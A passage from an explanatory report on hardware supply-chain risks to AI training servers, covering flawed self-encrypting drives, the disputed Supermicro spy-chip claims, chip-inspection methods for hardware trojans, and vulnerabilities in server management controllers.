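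Even sound drive encryption protects little while a server is running, since the drive is then unlocked. Meijer and van Gastel reject the argument, often made by manufacturers, that the key is safer inside the drive than in the computer's main memory. The computer usually keeps a secret in its own memory to unlock the drive after sleep, and the drive's controller holds the key in memory with little protection of its own. Training servers run around the clock, so self-encryption protects their data mostly once a drive leaves the building.

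### The Radboud audit

Meijer and van Gastel, both at Radboud University in the Netherlands, examined seven internal and two portable drive models from Crucial (a brand of the American company Micron), Samsung and SanDisk. They wanted to find out whether someone who had taken a switched-off drive could read it without the password.

For most models, the researchers began with the firmware updates that the makers offer for download. For others, they copied the firmware from the drive itself. They then read the machine code to learn how the drive handled passwords and keys, and where possible tested their conclusions by changing the code in a working drive. They never obtained the firmware of Samsung's T5, so they compared its encrypted security records from before and after they set a password. Restoring one small part of the old record unlocked the drive. A thief would not have the old record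 and so could not use this method, but the result confirmed that the password did not protect the key.

| Drive | Researchers' verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crucial MX100 and MX200 | Compromised | The password did not protect the key |
| Crucial MX300 | Compromised | Spare copies of the key had a blank password |
| Samsung T3 and T5 (portable) | Compromised | The password did not protect the key |
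| SanDisk X600 | Probably compromised | A spare copy of the key needed no password in most configurations |
| Samsung 840 EVO and 850 EVO | Depends on the settings | The password did not protect the key in one of the available modes |
| Samsung 950 PRO | Probably safe | Same weak mode, but few owners were likely to use it |

The MX100's firmware compared the password with a stored value and unlocked the drive if they matched. It did not use the password to decrypt the key, so the drive already held everything needed to read the data. After the researchers altered the comparison, the drive accepted any password.

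The MX300's designers did tie the key to the password. But when an owner set up encryption, the firmware also filled 18 unused password slots with copies of a key that opened all the protected data, and locked each copy with an all-zero password.

The 840 EVO could also keep an old, unprotected copy of its key after an owner first set a password, because flash does not allow overwriting in place. The researchers recovered data this way, but they found that an old copy remained after only about one update in 20 and disappeared within roughly a week of office use. The danger would be greatest if someone set a password on a drive just before sending it away. A contact at Samsung said the company had fixed the problem from the 850 EVO onwards.

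The three makers together sold about 60% of solid-state drives between 2014 and 2018. Meijer and van Gastel say the problem affects roughly that share of the market, but this overstates their findings, because the figure covers every drive the companies made and the researchers tested only nine models. None of those models was designed mainly for large storage systems, so the audit is better evidence of how drive encryption can fail than of how often it fails in data centres.

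### Firmware protection and the question of intent

All nine drives had safeguards against unauthorised firmware, such as checks of the maker's digital signature. They were better protected than the drives that the Equation Group altered, but Meijer and van Gastel got past the safeguards on several models. On the MX100 and MX200, a diagnostic command let software on the computer change the controller's memory. Malware could have used this command to infect the drive's firmware without the attacker having physical access.

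SanDisk's X600 stored the secret for signing updates inside the drive. Anyone who extracted it from one drive could have made updates that every X600 would accept. The X600 also had the same Marvell controller as Crucial's MX300, and the researchers found a flaw in that controller's startup code that let them bypass its signature check. Zaddach and colleagues had proposed using this kind of built-in code as a root of trust, which only works if the code is sound.

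Nothing in the audit points to sabotage. Meijer and van Gastel mainly blame the standards. The older one, ATA Security, was meant only to control access and does not require a drive to encrypt anything. The newer one, TCG Opal, requires encryption, but it also requires many other features, such as several passwords for separately locked areas. It does not explain how to derive the keys, and the industry group that wrote it published no working example.

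Three competing companies made similar errors, so a shared technical difficulty is a more likely explanation than a deliberate backdoor. Still, a spare key with a blank password is much like what one would expect of a backdoor in an encrypting drive.

The audit would also have missed some backdoors in the hardware. The researchers saw that the firmware took its keys from a random number generator built into the drive, but for the 840 EVO they assumed that the generator's output was secure. A chip designer who had made those numbers predictable could work out the keys, and the firmware would still look normal.

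### Windows and the makers' replies

BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, exposed people to the weakness even if they had never chosen to rely on their drive's encryption. If a drive reported that it could encrypt data, BitLocker by default used the drive's encryption and added none of its own. It also left part of the drive unprotected so that the computer could read how the disk was divided up. On the X600, this was one of the configurations in which the drive kept a copy of the key that needed no password.

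The researchers told Crucial, Samsung and Microsoft about the problems in early 2018 and went public on 5 November. The next day, Microsoft's *Guidance for configuring BitLocker to enforce software encryption* (2018) explained how to make Windows do the encrypting. If a drive was already in use, its owner also had to turn BitLocker off, wait for the drive to decrypt, and turn BitLocker back on. Microsoft listed the flaws as publicly known but not exploited.

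Crucial released new firmware for all its affected drives, according to TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*. Samsung updated its two portable models but advised owners of its EVO drives to use software encryption. Western Digital, which owns SanDisk, did not learn of the findings about its drive until December 2018, and it also confirmed them. Owners who installed an update could not check whether it had worked without repeating much of the researchers' analysis.

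Seagate told CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, that its self-encrypting drives were not affected and had "certified mitigations" against the threats in the study. The study did not include Seagate's drives, so its findings neither support nor contradict this.

Microsoft has since changed the default. A preview version of Windows 10 released before the paper was published no longer left encryption to the drive. Tenable's *CIS MS Windows 11 Enterprise Level 2 Bitlocker v1.0.0*, a set of security checks for Windows 11, recommends keeping BitLocker's hardware encryption setting disabled and lists that as the default. The change does not automatically protect drives that already had BitLocker on, because Windows checks the setting only when someone turns BitLocker on.

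### Initio's controllers and their Chinese owner

Initio's bridge controllers connect the drive inside a portable case to a computer's USB port, and some also encrypt the data that passes through. The company, founded in 1994, supplied drive makers including Western Digital and Seagate.

Initio's change of owner was public but attracted little attention. Digitimes' *Chinese Semiconductor Industry's Latest Move*, a press release from January 2016, announced that the Chinese controller maker Sage Microelectronique had bought Initio on the last day of 2015. Sage acquired the bridge controllers, the related intellectual property and the brand. In July 2021, the US government added Sage to its Entity List of organisations to which American companies may not export without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) names the company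 as Hangzhou Hualan Microelectronics, with Sage Micro as an alias. The government listed Hualan for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American goods to help modernise the Chinese military. The notice contains no accusation that Hualan tampered with its own chips.

*Wired* reported that encrypted drives sold under Western and Japanese brands contained Initio's controllers, and its headline named the US Navy, NATO and NASA. These sales did not breach the Entity List. In its summary of the article, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes its analyst Emily Weinstein pointing out that the list controls exports. It restricts what American companies may sell to Hualan, though many buyers also treat it as a warning against purchases. Sales to an agency do not show what kind of data it kept on the drives.

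Independent researchers have found serious flaws in some products that contain these controllers. In 2022, the German security company SySS examined Verbatim's Keypad Secure, a portable drive that the owner unlocks by typing a PIN on its case. The firmware of its Initio controller encrypted identical blocks of data identically, so patterns in the data remained visible. SySS also warned that an attacker with brief access to the drive during delivery could install firmware that always used a key the attacker knew. The drive would appear to work normally, and the attacker could read its data after getting hold of it again. A dishonest controller maker could do the same at the factory.

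Verbatim released new firmware that year. When SySS tested the drive again in 2025, a more suitable form of encryption had removed the visible patterns, but the main problem remained, because an attacker could still copy everything needed to test PINs on another computer. heise online's *Verbatim's encrypting USB drives remain insecure* reports that a demonstration broke the encryption in less than nine seconds. The drives also failed to lock after 20 wrong entries, as they were supposed to. That limit would have given a thief a one in 5,000 chance of guessing a random five-digit PIN. The drives had no root of trust to check their firmware, so the tester, Matthias Deeg, could load altered versions.

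These are vulnerabilities, and nobody has shown that Initio or Hualan put a backdoor in the controllers. It is also unclear who is responsible for the flaws. Deeg found that Verbatim had used three different bridge chips over time, and that the latest version again seemed to leave patterns in the encrypted data. If one drive maker's products have similar faults with different chips, the controller may be only part of the cause.

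Apricorn, an American maker of encrypted portable drives, replied to the *Wired* article in *How a Shady Chinese Firm’s Encryption Chips Got Inside the US Navy* (2024), calling the scenarios "speculative and theoretical". The company says it trusts no component by itself, pays outside specialists to attack its products, and has had no report of a successful attack in more than 17 years and 2.5 million devices. It also says an attacker would need physical possession of the drive.

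The outside testing is relevant, but its value depends on whether the testers examined the controller's firmware and random numbers, and the reply does not include that detail. The lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence, because a thief who decrypts a stolen drive leaves no trace the owner could find. The need for physical possession is not very reassuring either, since people buy encrypted drives in case they lose them.

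The ownership may have changed again. Hong Tong Technology (2025), a Taiwanese company, announced that it had bought Initio's entire encryption product line in September 2024, including the controllers, firmware and intellectual property. It said manufacturing had always been in Taiwan and would stay there. This is the buyer's own account, and it does not mention Hualan. A sale of the product line would not alter the controllers in drives that customers already own, and it would not necessarily change who owned the rest of Initio. Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Company Office Registration* lists a Hong Kong company called Initio as having mainland Chinese investors, in an entry last modified in April 2026.

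Initio's chips are for portable drives, so they would not normally be in a training cluster's main storage. But the weights of a model like Lablup's would fit on a single portable drive. If a laboratory moved weights between sites this way and a courier lost the drive, the laboratory would depend on the drive's encryption to protect them.

### Brand names and certificates

**The brand on a drive does not tell the buyer who made or owns the controller.** Initio's ownership changed between 2014 and 2016, but the name on its chips stayed the same. Even a careful buyer could have missed Initio's connection to Hualan after 2021, because the Entity List gives five aliases for Hualan and Initio is not among them. Apricorn says it does not share component details with customers, so some buyers cannot find out even by asking.

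Buyers could not have judged whether the encryption worked from the manufacturer's nationality. The drives that failed in the Radboud audit came from American and South Korean companies. Chinese ownership raises a different concern, that a government might later pressure the company to add a backdoor. Checking ownership and checking firmware are both useful, but neither can replace the other.

**Passing a standard test does not show that a drive protects its key.** Meijer and van Gastel explain that compliance tests for drive encryption send a series of commands and check the drive's responses. A drive that rejects a wrong password responds correctly, even if the password has nothing to do with the encryption, as in the MX100. Outsiders discovered the weaknesses only when they reverse-engineered the firmware.

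Some certificates involve a closer examination. Apricorn cites validation under FIPS, the US government standards for cryptographic equipment. Meijer and van Gastel do not report whether any of their nine drives was FIPS-validated, so their results are evidence against compliance tests but provide little evidence about FIPS. A buyer would need to know whether the certificate covers the exact controller and firmware version in the drive, and whether the examiners checked how the drive derives and stores its keys.

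Meijer and van Gastel recommended simpler standards with a public working example, and independent tests that cover the cryptography itself. They also urged makers to publish their designs and code. Apricorn, by contrast, describes the secrecy of its components as an additional protection. Secrecy does slow an attacker, but Meijer and van Gastel found the flaws without published designs, and a capable attacker could have done the same, though most buyers could not.

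## The Supermicro claim and the search for altered chips

The Radboud researchers could read a drive's firmware, but they had to assume the chip running it was sound. An attacker with access to a factory might add a chip to a circuit board or change the circuits inside an existing chip. The best-known claim that this has happened concerns Supermicro, an American maker of servers and storage systems. The claim is still disputed, partly because a hardware implant is hard to confirm and even harder to rule out.

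### Bloomberg's two reports

On 4 October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that the Chinese military had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro's server motherboards during manufacture in China. According to Meyer's (2018) summary of the allegations, *China’s Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*, the chips looked like signal conditioning couplers, an ordinary component, and let spies alter a server's operating system and control the machine remotely. Security testers supposedly found the first ones in 2015, in servers from Elemental, a video-compression company that Amazon was about to buy. Apple supposedly found others the same year, and Amazon supposedly found more in China. The chips allegedly reached around 30 companies and several US government agencies, according to Reuters' *UK cyber security agency backs Apple, Amazon China hack denials*.

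Bloomberg relied on 17 unnamed people, including six current or former senior national security officials, two people at Amazon's cloud division and three at Apple. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2018), Bloomberg stood by the story and said these sources had confirmed "the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks". That wording does not show how many of them had confirmed the chips themselves.

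In February 2021, according to the data-centre trade publication DCD, the same journalists alleged that in 2010 the US Department of Defense had found thousands of its servers sending network data to China because of hidden chips on Supermicro boards. Officials reportedly left many of the servers as they were, to avoid alerting China while they worked out what the spies wanted. The journalists also alleged that the FBI had begun monitoring a small group of Supermicro employees in 2012 and that Intel had a similar incident in 2014. The theory was that Chinese agents had infiltrated Supermicro or one of its manufacturers, and Bloomberg did not accuse the company of taking part.

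The second report named some of its sources, but much of their knowledge was indirect. Several technology employees said the FBI had briefed them, and a security executive had heard from the US Air Force about a chip. These briefings are evidence of what officials suspected, but the people briefed may not have seen an altered board. *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions* (Hackett, 2021) quotes Matt Tait, a security specialist at the University of Texas, who called the sourcing third- and fourth-hand and challenged Bloomberg to publish any documents it had.

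### The denials and the outside audit

Apple (2018) denied the first report in unusual detail. It said it had never found malicious chips in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident and was not under a gag order. iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018) quotes a letter to Congress from George Stathakopoulos, Apple's head of information security, who said the company's tools continuously scanned for the outgoing traffic such a chip would cause and had found nothing.

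Amazon's cloud division, AWS, replied in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*. AWS said that it had commissioned only one outside security assessment of Elemental, which identified no modified hardware, and that Bloomberg admitted it had never seen the assessment. AWS did not say whether the assessors looked closely at the circuit boards, so the lack of any reported chips is weak evidence that there were none. AWS also said it had never found altered hardware in any of its data centres, which directly contradicts Bloomberg.

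Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had no reason to doubt the companies' assessments, and the US Department of Homeland Security soon said much the same, as Reuters' *DHS says no reason to doubt firms’ China hack denials* (2018) reported. Neither agency said it had inspected any boards.

Officials went further the following week, according to CyberScoop's *U.S. officials say supply-chain threat is ‘very real’ regardless of Bloomberg story*. Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen told senators that her department had no evidence supporting the article. Rob Joyce of the NSA said government investigators had so far found nothing to support it. FBI director Christopher Wray advised senators to be careful what they read but, following bureau practice, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In 2021, the NSA stood by its earlier comments and said it could not confirm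 that the newly described incident had occurred, according to Supermicro (2021).

Supermicro hired an outside company to test its boards. In December 2018, it told customers in a letter that the investigators had found no malicious hardware in a "representative sample" of motherboards, including the type shown in Bloomberg's article (Supermicro, 2018). *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* (Menn, 2018) identified the investigators as Nardello & Co. A person familiar with the work told Menn that they had also examined software and design files and looked for unauthorised signals leaving the boards.

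The audit is good evidence against a malicious chip on every board of the tested types, but much weaker evidence against tampering with a few boards meant for particular customers, because the investigators might not have received any of those. The letter does not give the number of boards tested, and the number needed to find an altered board depends on how many an attacker altered. Supermicro also paid for the audit and announced the result itself, although customers could ask for more detail.

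### What the evidence supports

Bloomberg's specific claims about Apple and Amazon are probably wrong. Both companies are in a position to know, they denied particular events rather than offering a general reassurance, and they could face legal action if they misled investors. Anonymous sources can be right about secret operations, but Bloomberg offered nothing to outweigh the denials, and its second report did not develop the claims about the two companies.

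Hackett also asked why none of the alleged chips had become public in the more than two years since the first report. Their absence seriously weakens a story about thousands of boards at dozens of organisations, because companies replace and resell servers, and an independent laboratory would need only one altered board to publish photographs and measurements. It is weaker evidence against a small operation, especially if investigators kept the few boards they found.

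Some smaller incidents did happen. Apple acknowledged finding an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory in 2016, and judged the infection accidental. It suggested that Bloomberg's sources had confused the driver with a hardware attack. That could explain part of the first report, but hardly the alleged events of 2010 at the Department of Defense. Supermicro acknowledged that an Intel employee had once raised a concern, which Supermicro could not verify. It also acknowledged replacing an older update site with a more secure one.

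The FBI may also have investigated without finding a chip. Officials can investigate a suspicion for years, and people briefed on it may remember it as an established fact. On the public evidence, an investigation is plausible, a small targeted operation is possible, and widespread use of hidden chips is unlikely.

Supermicro's share price still fell sharply after the accusation, though it later recovered. DCD reports that the company moved manufacturing out of China because customers were worried. The move might reduce one kind of risk, but it would not help a customer check a board already in a server.

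### Inspecting a board and the chips on it

An added component and an altered chip require different inspections. The chips that Bloomberg described would have been separate parts on a motherboard, large enough to see. An altered circuit inside a storage controller would be far smaller and hidden in the controller's ordinary package. A flaw in a management controller might give an attacker similar access without any physical change.

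Visual comparison is the simplest check. Supermicro says its staff and contractors use automated cameras, human inspection and electrical tests to compare boards with their design. This should reveal an extra part or one in the wrong place. But it could miss a malicious part that replaces a legitimate one of the same size and shape, which matters because the alleged chip was said to look like a coupler.

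An auditor can learn little about a component's contents from its outside. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, recalls an earlier investigation of a faulty batch of microSD memory cards. The cards all had the same brand and capacity, but Huang dissolved their plastic cases in acid and found that the chips inside varied widely. Some cards appeared to come from unauthorised production runs. An auditor who opened a few of them would have seen many differences but had no easy way to tell whether they came from tampering or an ordinary change of supplier.

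X-rays can image the inside of a chip's package without damaging it. Ordinary X-rays show the size of the silicon chip and the position of its connecting wires, but not the pattern of its transistors, because silicon is nearly transparent to them. X-ray ptychography can map the transistors, but its light source is a particle accelerator the size of a building, so the owner has to send the chip to one of a few facilities in the world. Huang points out that someone could tamper with the chip on the way there or back.

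Electrical tests feed signals into a chip and check its outputs, or measure its power use and timing. They are cheap and leave the chip intact, but they can miss a hidden circuit that behaves normally until it receives a rare trigger. A more elaborate implant could detect a test and produce the expected outputs.

**Infrared imaging** relies on silicon being transparent at wavelengths a little longer than visible light. Huang removed the infrared filter from an ordinary digital camera and photographed chips through their backs while they were still attached to circuit boards. The method works only if the package leaves the back of the silicon exposed.

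The images showed memory blocks and other large structures, but not individual logic gates, the small circuits that perform single operations. In one image, each pixel covered about 1.67 micrometres, while a gate in a 28-nanometre chip is only about 0.8 micrometres tall. Huang therefore proposes combining infrared images with a self-test built into the chip. A circuit large enough to fake the self-test should be large enough to appear in the image. Huang has not yet tested this proposal against a malicious chip.

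A scanning electron microscope can show individual transistors. It images only surfaces, so an examiner must first grind or etch away the material covering the transistors, which destroys the chip. The result applies only to that chip, so the buyer has to infer that the chips still in use are the same.

| Method | What it reveals | What it misses | Is the part destroyed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual comparison | Extra, missing or moved components | Disguised components and changes inside chips | No |
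| Ordinary X-ray | Chip size and connecting wires | The pattern of transistors | No |
| X-ray ptychography | The pattern of transistors | Changes to the silicon's electrical properties alone | No, but it must travel to a special facility |
| Electrical tests | Wrong outputs, unusual power use or timing | Circuits waiting for a rare trigger | No |
| Infrared imaging | Memory blocks and other large structures | Individual gates, and chips in opaque packages | No |
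| Electron microscope | Transistors and their contacts | Gates that look alike, and most changes to electrical properties alone | Yes |

The changes to electrical properties in the table come from doping, the addition of impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. Altering only the doping can disable a security function without changing the visible layout. Specialized electron microscopy can sometimes reveal such changes, but using it across an entire chip would be expensive.

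### A blind trial with 40 changes

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 study in which Endres Puschner and colleagues tested electron-microscope inspection on chips from four generations of manufacturing technology (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres). A smaller number means smaller, more densely packed circuits. Team member Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the researchers had both the finished chips and the original design files.

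The researchers could not alter chips that a factory had already made, so Moos made small changes to copies of the design files instead. The inspectors did not know what had changed or where. For the comparison, this is equivalent to altering the chips, because an inspector sees the same kind of mismatch either way.

The inspectors prepared the chips with chemicals and mechanical polishing, then took several thousand images of the lowest layers. Software aligned the images with the design files and compared more than 1.5 million standard cells. Each cell is a ready-made building block that performs a simple operation, such as combining two signals. The alignment was difficult. On the 28-nanometre chip, a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells.

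The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three it missed were on the 28-nanometre chip, the newest of the four generations. The software also raised about 500 false alarms, roughly one for every 3,000 cells, which is few enough for people to check by hand.

The overall success rate of 37 out of 40 makes the newest chip look easier to inspect than it was. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) gives separate results for the 24 changes that replaced one standard cell with another, six on each chip. Puschner's team found all six on each of the older chips but only three of the six on the newest, 28-nanometre chip, where 343 of the false alarms also occurred. Six changes are too few for a precise detection rate, but a buyer concerned about a controller with even smaller features should not expect the overall rate to apply.

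### Different circuits that look the same

The Bochum researchers hoped that cleaner rooms, better microscopes and machine learning would remove the remaining errors. Dorschel and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original trial, re-examined the published images to see whether that was realistic. They concluded that better images would help but could not remove every error, because some cells with different functions look the same.

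They compared cells by their vias, the small vertical contacts that appear as bright dots in the images. For each type of cell, they combined up to 50 examples to average out dust and noise. They then aligned two types and calculated their similarity:

similarity = contacts that match ÷ all distinct contacts in the two cells

In one example, the two cells had 16 distinct contacts between them and 12 matched, giving a similarity of 0.75. A score of 1 means the cells can't be told apart by their contacts. The researchers compared only cells with the same width and different functions, because an attacker could swap such cells without disturbing the surrounding layout.

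The average similarity was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the older chips and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. Five pairs of cells on the 28-nanometre chip had identical contact patterns, compared with one pair each at 90 and 40 nanometres. No pairs were identical at 65 nanometres, although the closest scored 0.97. Many of the lookalikes were logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it.

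The team's comparison method also improved detection, finding all 24 replaced cells in the original trial. False alarms fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometres, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nanometres, where bright spots in the images resembled contacts. This success is consistent with the finding about lookalikes, because the original trial did not try to make its replacements hard to see, whereas a skilled attacker would choose a pair that looks identical.

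Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor, to see what such an attacker could do. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version made the processor treat every program as fully trusted. On a real chip, this could let software read protected keys or bypass firmware checks at startup. A storage controller with this weakness might accept firmware that its signature check should reject.

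The researchers did not manufacture the altered processor. They judged that an inspector would miss the change based on the earlier images of the same kinds of cell. The backdoor also had no trigger, so a test that had an ordinary program try to use a forbidden function would expose it. Hiding it from such a test would take more changes, which would give an inspector more to find.

One defence, available only to a chip's designer, is to leave out cell types that look identical to others. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine cell types in the identical pairs at 28 nanometres, the design's area grew by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker at the factory could still insert an excluded cell, but it would no longer look the same as the cell it replaced. A large buyer could ask a controller maker to adopt this rule for future chips.

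### The need for a trusted design

All of these results depend on inspectors having trustworthy design files. Puschner's team had them because a colleague had designed the chips, and Dorschel and colleagues explicitly assume that the finished design is free of backdoors. Their methods are therefore meant for a company that trusts its own design but not the factory that makes the chips.

A buyer of imported drives normally has nothing to compare the images with, because the controller's design is a trade secret. Huang makes the same point about infrared inspection, where an inspector does not know what to look for if the design is closed. Even if the manufacturer supplied its files, they would be of limited use if the manufacturer itself was under suspicion. A backdoor in the original design would appear in both the files and the chip, so the comparison would find no difference.

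The same difficulty affects circuit boards. The security executive quoted in Bloomberg's second report said the alleged chip "was architected onto the final device", meaning that nobody had soldered it on afterwards. If that were true and the design files also included the chip, Supermicro's routine comparison of boards with their design would not have detected it.

A buyer without design files can compare several units. This might reveal a drive that someone altered during shipping, or a factory batch that differs from earlier ones, but it cannot reveal a backdoor that every unit contains. Differences between units don't prove tampering, since manufacturers change suppliers and revise chips without announcing it, as the microSD cards showed. A buyer would need either the manufacturer's help to explain the differences or a database of known chips, such as the one Huang hopes hobbyists and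 engineers will build.

Physical inspection also can't detect a backdoor if the attacker changes only the firmware. The drives that the Equation Group altered would have contained ordinary chips on ordinary boards. Monitoring network traffic, as Apple says it does, requires no design files and could catch a hardware or firmware backdoor when it sends data out. It would not catch a backdoor that alters training data or waits to disable a drive.

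### Checks before manufacture

Much recent research looks for weaknesses in a chip's design before a factory makes the chip. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that use language models to identify which parts of a design need protection, suggest possible attacks and write tests. The paper also tries this approach on one module of NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. The module relays configuration requests to other parts of the accelerator.

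The automated system wrote tests that sent 31 requests to the module in simulation. Thirty reached other parts of the accelerator without any check that the sender had permission, and the other went to an unused address. Hasan and colleagues do not claim that products containing NVDLA are open to attack, because another part of the chip might block unauthorised requests first. The experiment is evidence that AI can help find and test a possible vulnerability. It did not involve a deliberately hidden backdoor or a manufactured chip.

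Designers can also lay out a chip so that a dishonest factory has less opportunity to add circuits. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 designers in four teams tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometre process while three specialists attacked them. The attackers could still exploit some weaknesses in even the highly optimised layouts. The contest took place entirely before manufacture, so it did not test whether an inspector could find added circuits in a finished chip.

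AI could make pre-manufacture checks cheaper and more thorough, but a drive buyer cannot run them without the controller's design. The controller maker would have to run them or give an independent laboratory access to the design files. The laboratory would then need to confirm that the chips on sale match the design it examined, which means destroying samples to image them with an electron microscope.

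## Management controllers and storage appliances as hiding places

The spy chips in Bloomberg's story would have given attackers remote control of a server. A server's management controller already has that control, so an attacker who finds a flaw in its firmware needs no extra chip. Intruders linked to China have also hidden in storage appliances since at least 2024, some for more than a year before anyone noticed. Outsiders exploited the vulnerabilities in these devices after delivery, and several of the vulnerabilities were in American products. Nobody has shown that a manufacturer left them there for spies.

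### Why intruders choose these devices

A management controller lets an administrator restart a server, use its screen and keyboard from another building, start it from a virtual disk and install new firmware. An intruder who takes over the controller gets the same powers. The owner's security software runs on the server's operating system, so it cannot monitor the controller.

A storage appliance usually runs a common operating system such as Linux, but its owner often cannot install security software on it. Most appliances lack the software that watches for suspicious behaviour on an office laptop, so an intruder does not have to evade it. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google and its incident-response company Mandiant, found that organisations also often leave appliances off their inventories, do not monitor them and do not collect their logs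 centrally.

Old weaknesses also persist in this equipment. Many management controllers still use a login method from 2004. Security researchers have known since 2013 that a controller using this method will give a scrambled form of a user's password to anyone who asks, before they log in. The attacker can then test guesses on another computer, where the controller's owner cannot see the failed attempts. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that the security company Lava found 36,872 controllers that answered from the public internet, and that two-thirds of them gave out these scrambled passwords.

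Supermicro made most of the servers in Lava's count. It gives each new server its own random ten-letter password, which allows 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possibilities. Lava estimated that eight graphics processors could try them all in about an hour. Its researchers recovered the passwords of two servers at an American company that rents out machines for graphics-processor work and permits such tests. The company then closed the exposure. An owner can avoid the problem by replacing the factory password with a much longer one and keeping the controller off the internet.

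Kerner's *Out of band, out of mind* reports a scan by the security researcher HD Moore that found roughly 51,000 controllers on the internet. Between 23,000 and 25,000 of them gave out a password hash, which supports Lava's count of 24,650. Moore and Lava both drew partly on the same search engine for connected devices, so their counts are not fully independent.

Training servers should not be on the public internet, so Moore's findings about internal networks matter more for them. In August 2026, Moore disclosed 123 vulnerabilities in management controllers and related equipment from eight suppliers, most of them still unpatched. Previously, an attacker already inside an organisation's network could get into about 12% of the controllers there without cracking a password. The new vulnerabilities raised that share to about a third. These figures come from customers of Moore's company, runZero,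 and may not be typical of AI data centres.

Supermicro introduced one of the flaws while trying to stop its controllers from leaking password hashes. The fix added a fixed password that Moore found let attackers in, which looks like a mistake. Remote control is the advertised purpose of management controllers, which makes it a maintenance function, so Moore's phrase for them, "a sanctioned backdoor", is loose.

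A separate management network, like the one in Lablup's cluster, keeps most attackers away from the controllers. However, on many servers the controller shares a network port with the server itself. Moore explained that after a reset, a controller can obtain an address on whatever network the cable connects to. An operator who separated the networks at installation therefore needs to check periodically that they are still separate.

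### NVIDIA's attack on management firmware

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes what an attacker can do after reaching a controller. NVIDIA makes most of the chips used to train AI models, and its own servers contain management controllers that run outside suppliers' firmware. Its security team examined a widely used firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI). The team worked from a copy of the firmware, without source code, and found 18 vulnerabilities and built working attacks for nine.

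One attack started with the password weakness from 2013, which works only if the attacker knows a valid username. The firmware compared usernames letter by letter and stopped at the first difference, so a guess with more correct letters took slightly longer to reject. The team could work out a valid username by measuring these delays, then use the 2013 weakness to test passwords offline. After logging in, the team found that the firmware stored users' encrypted passwords together with the keys to decrypt them.

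Attackers could exploit another flaw without logging in. The firmware copied part of a login request into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it would fit, so an overly long request could make the controller run the attacker's code. The firmware lacked several protections, standard in modern operating systems, that make this kind of error harder to exploit, and the team found the attack fairly easy to build.

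The team then used the controller's remote screen and keyboard to change the server's startup settings and take control of its operating system without any user's password. Secure Boot, a feature that allows only approved software to start, was switched off on this server. But the team also confirmed that the controller could turn Secure Boot off by writing to the memory chip that holds the startup settings.

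An attacker in this position controls the server's operating system and so has little need to alter a drive's firmware. The operating system can read and change every file it has permission to use, both on the server's own drives and on shared storage. Encryption inside the drive does not prevent this while the server is running.

AMI fixed the vulnerabilities, and NVIDIA published its own security notices so that its customers would learn of them sooner. The team's results apply to one firmware package on the equipment it tested, and some of the attacks required a login. The findings are still strong evidence of poor firmware quality, because the missing protections are basic and AMI supplies many server makers.

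Attackers have used another flaw in AMI's firmware, CVE-2024-54085, in real attacks. It allowed someone who could reach the controller over a network to bypass its login. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its public list of known exploited vulnerabilities in June 2025. CISA named no attacker or victim in the listing, so it is not evidence of an attack on AI servers. Malware has also been found in the management firmware itself. Help Net Security mentions iLOBleed, which earlier researchers found in controllers from the American company HPE and connected to destructive attacks on servers.

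### Why ordinary security tools miss a compromised controller

Eclypsium's *Securing Your Data Center Servers at the Component Level* quotes the main warnings from the joint guidance on management controllers that the NSA and CISA issued in 2023. An attacker who takes over a controller could change data on any attached storage, disable Secure Boot or the server's security chip, and spread malware to other machines. The agencies also listed tools they considered ineffective against such an attacker, including antivirus programs, software that monitors for suspicious behaviour, network intrusion detection and attestation by the server's security chip.

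Most of these tools fail because they examine the server, while the malicious code runs on the controller's own processor. Antivirus programs inspect the server's files and activity. The security chip's attestation covers the software that the server loaded at startup, which may be genuine even if the controller's firmware is not. Reinstalling the server's operating system also fails, because it leaves the controller's firmware unchanged.

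The warning seems too sweeping about network monitoring. A controller that begins to contact unfamiliar machines produces traffic that a sensor on the management network could record, and NVIDIA advises operators to log controllers' logins and changes to their firmware and settings. Monitoring helps little if the sensors cover only the ordinary network. Unlike the NSA and CISA, the American company Eclypsium benefits from the warning, because it sells tools to fill this gap.

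### Changing a running model's answers

In October 2026, Eclypsium demonstrated an attack that reached the model itself, involving a data-processing unit (DPU). A DPU is a computer on a network card that takes over networking, encryption and security tasks from the server's main processor. It can exchange data directly with the server's memory, which is fast but also gives a compromised DPU a way to reach the data the server is processing.

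Eclypsium's researchers had attacked the DPU, which data centres buy partly to shield their servers, in an earlier project. *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, by Lyakhov and Michael, describes how they bypassed the startup checks on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 and installed malware that ran before the DPU's own operating system. From there they attacked the server's memory.

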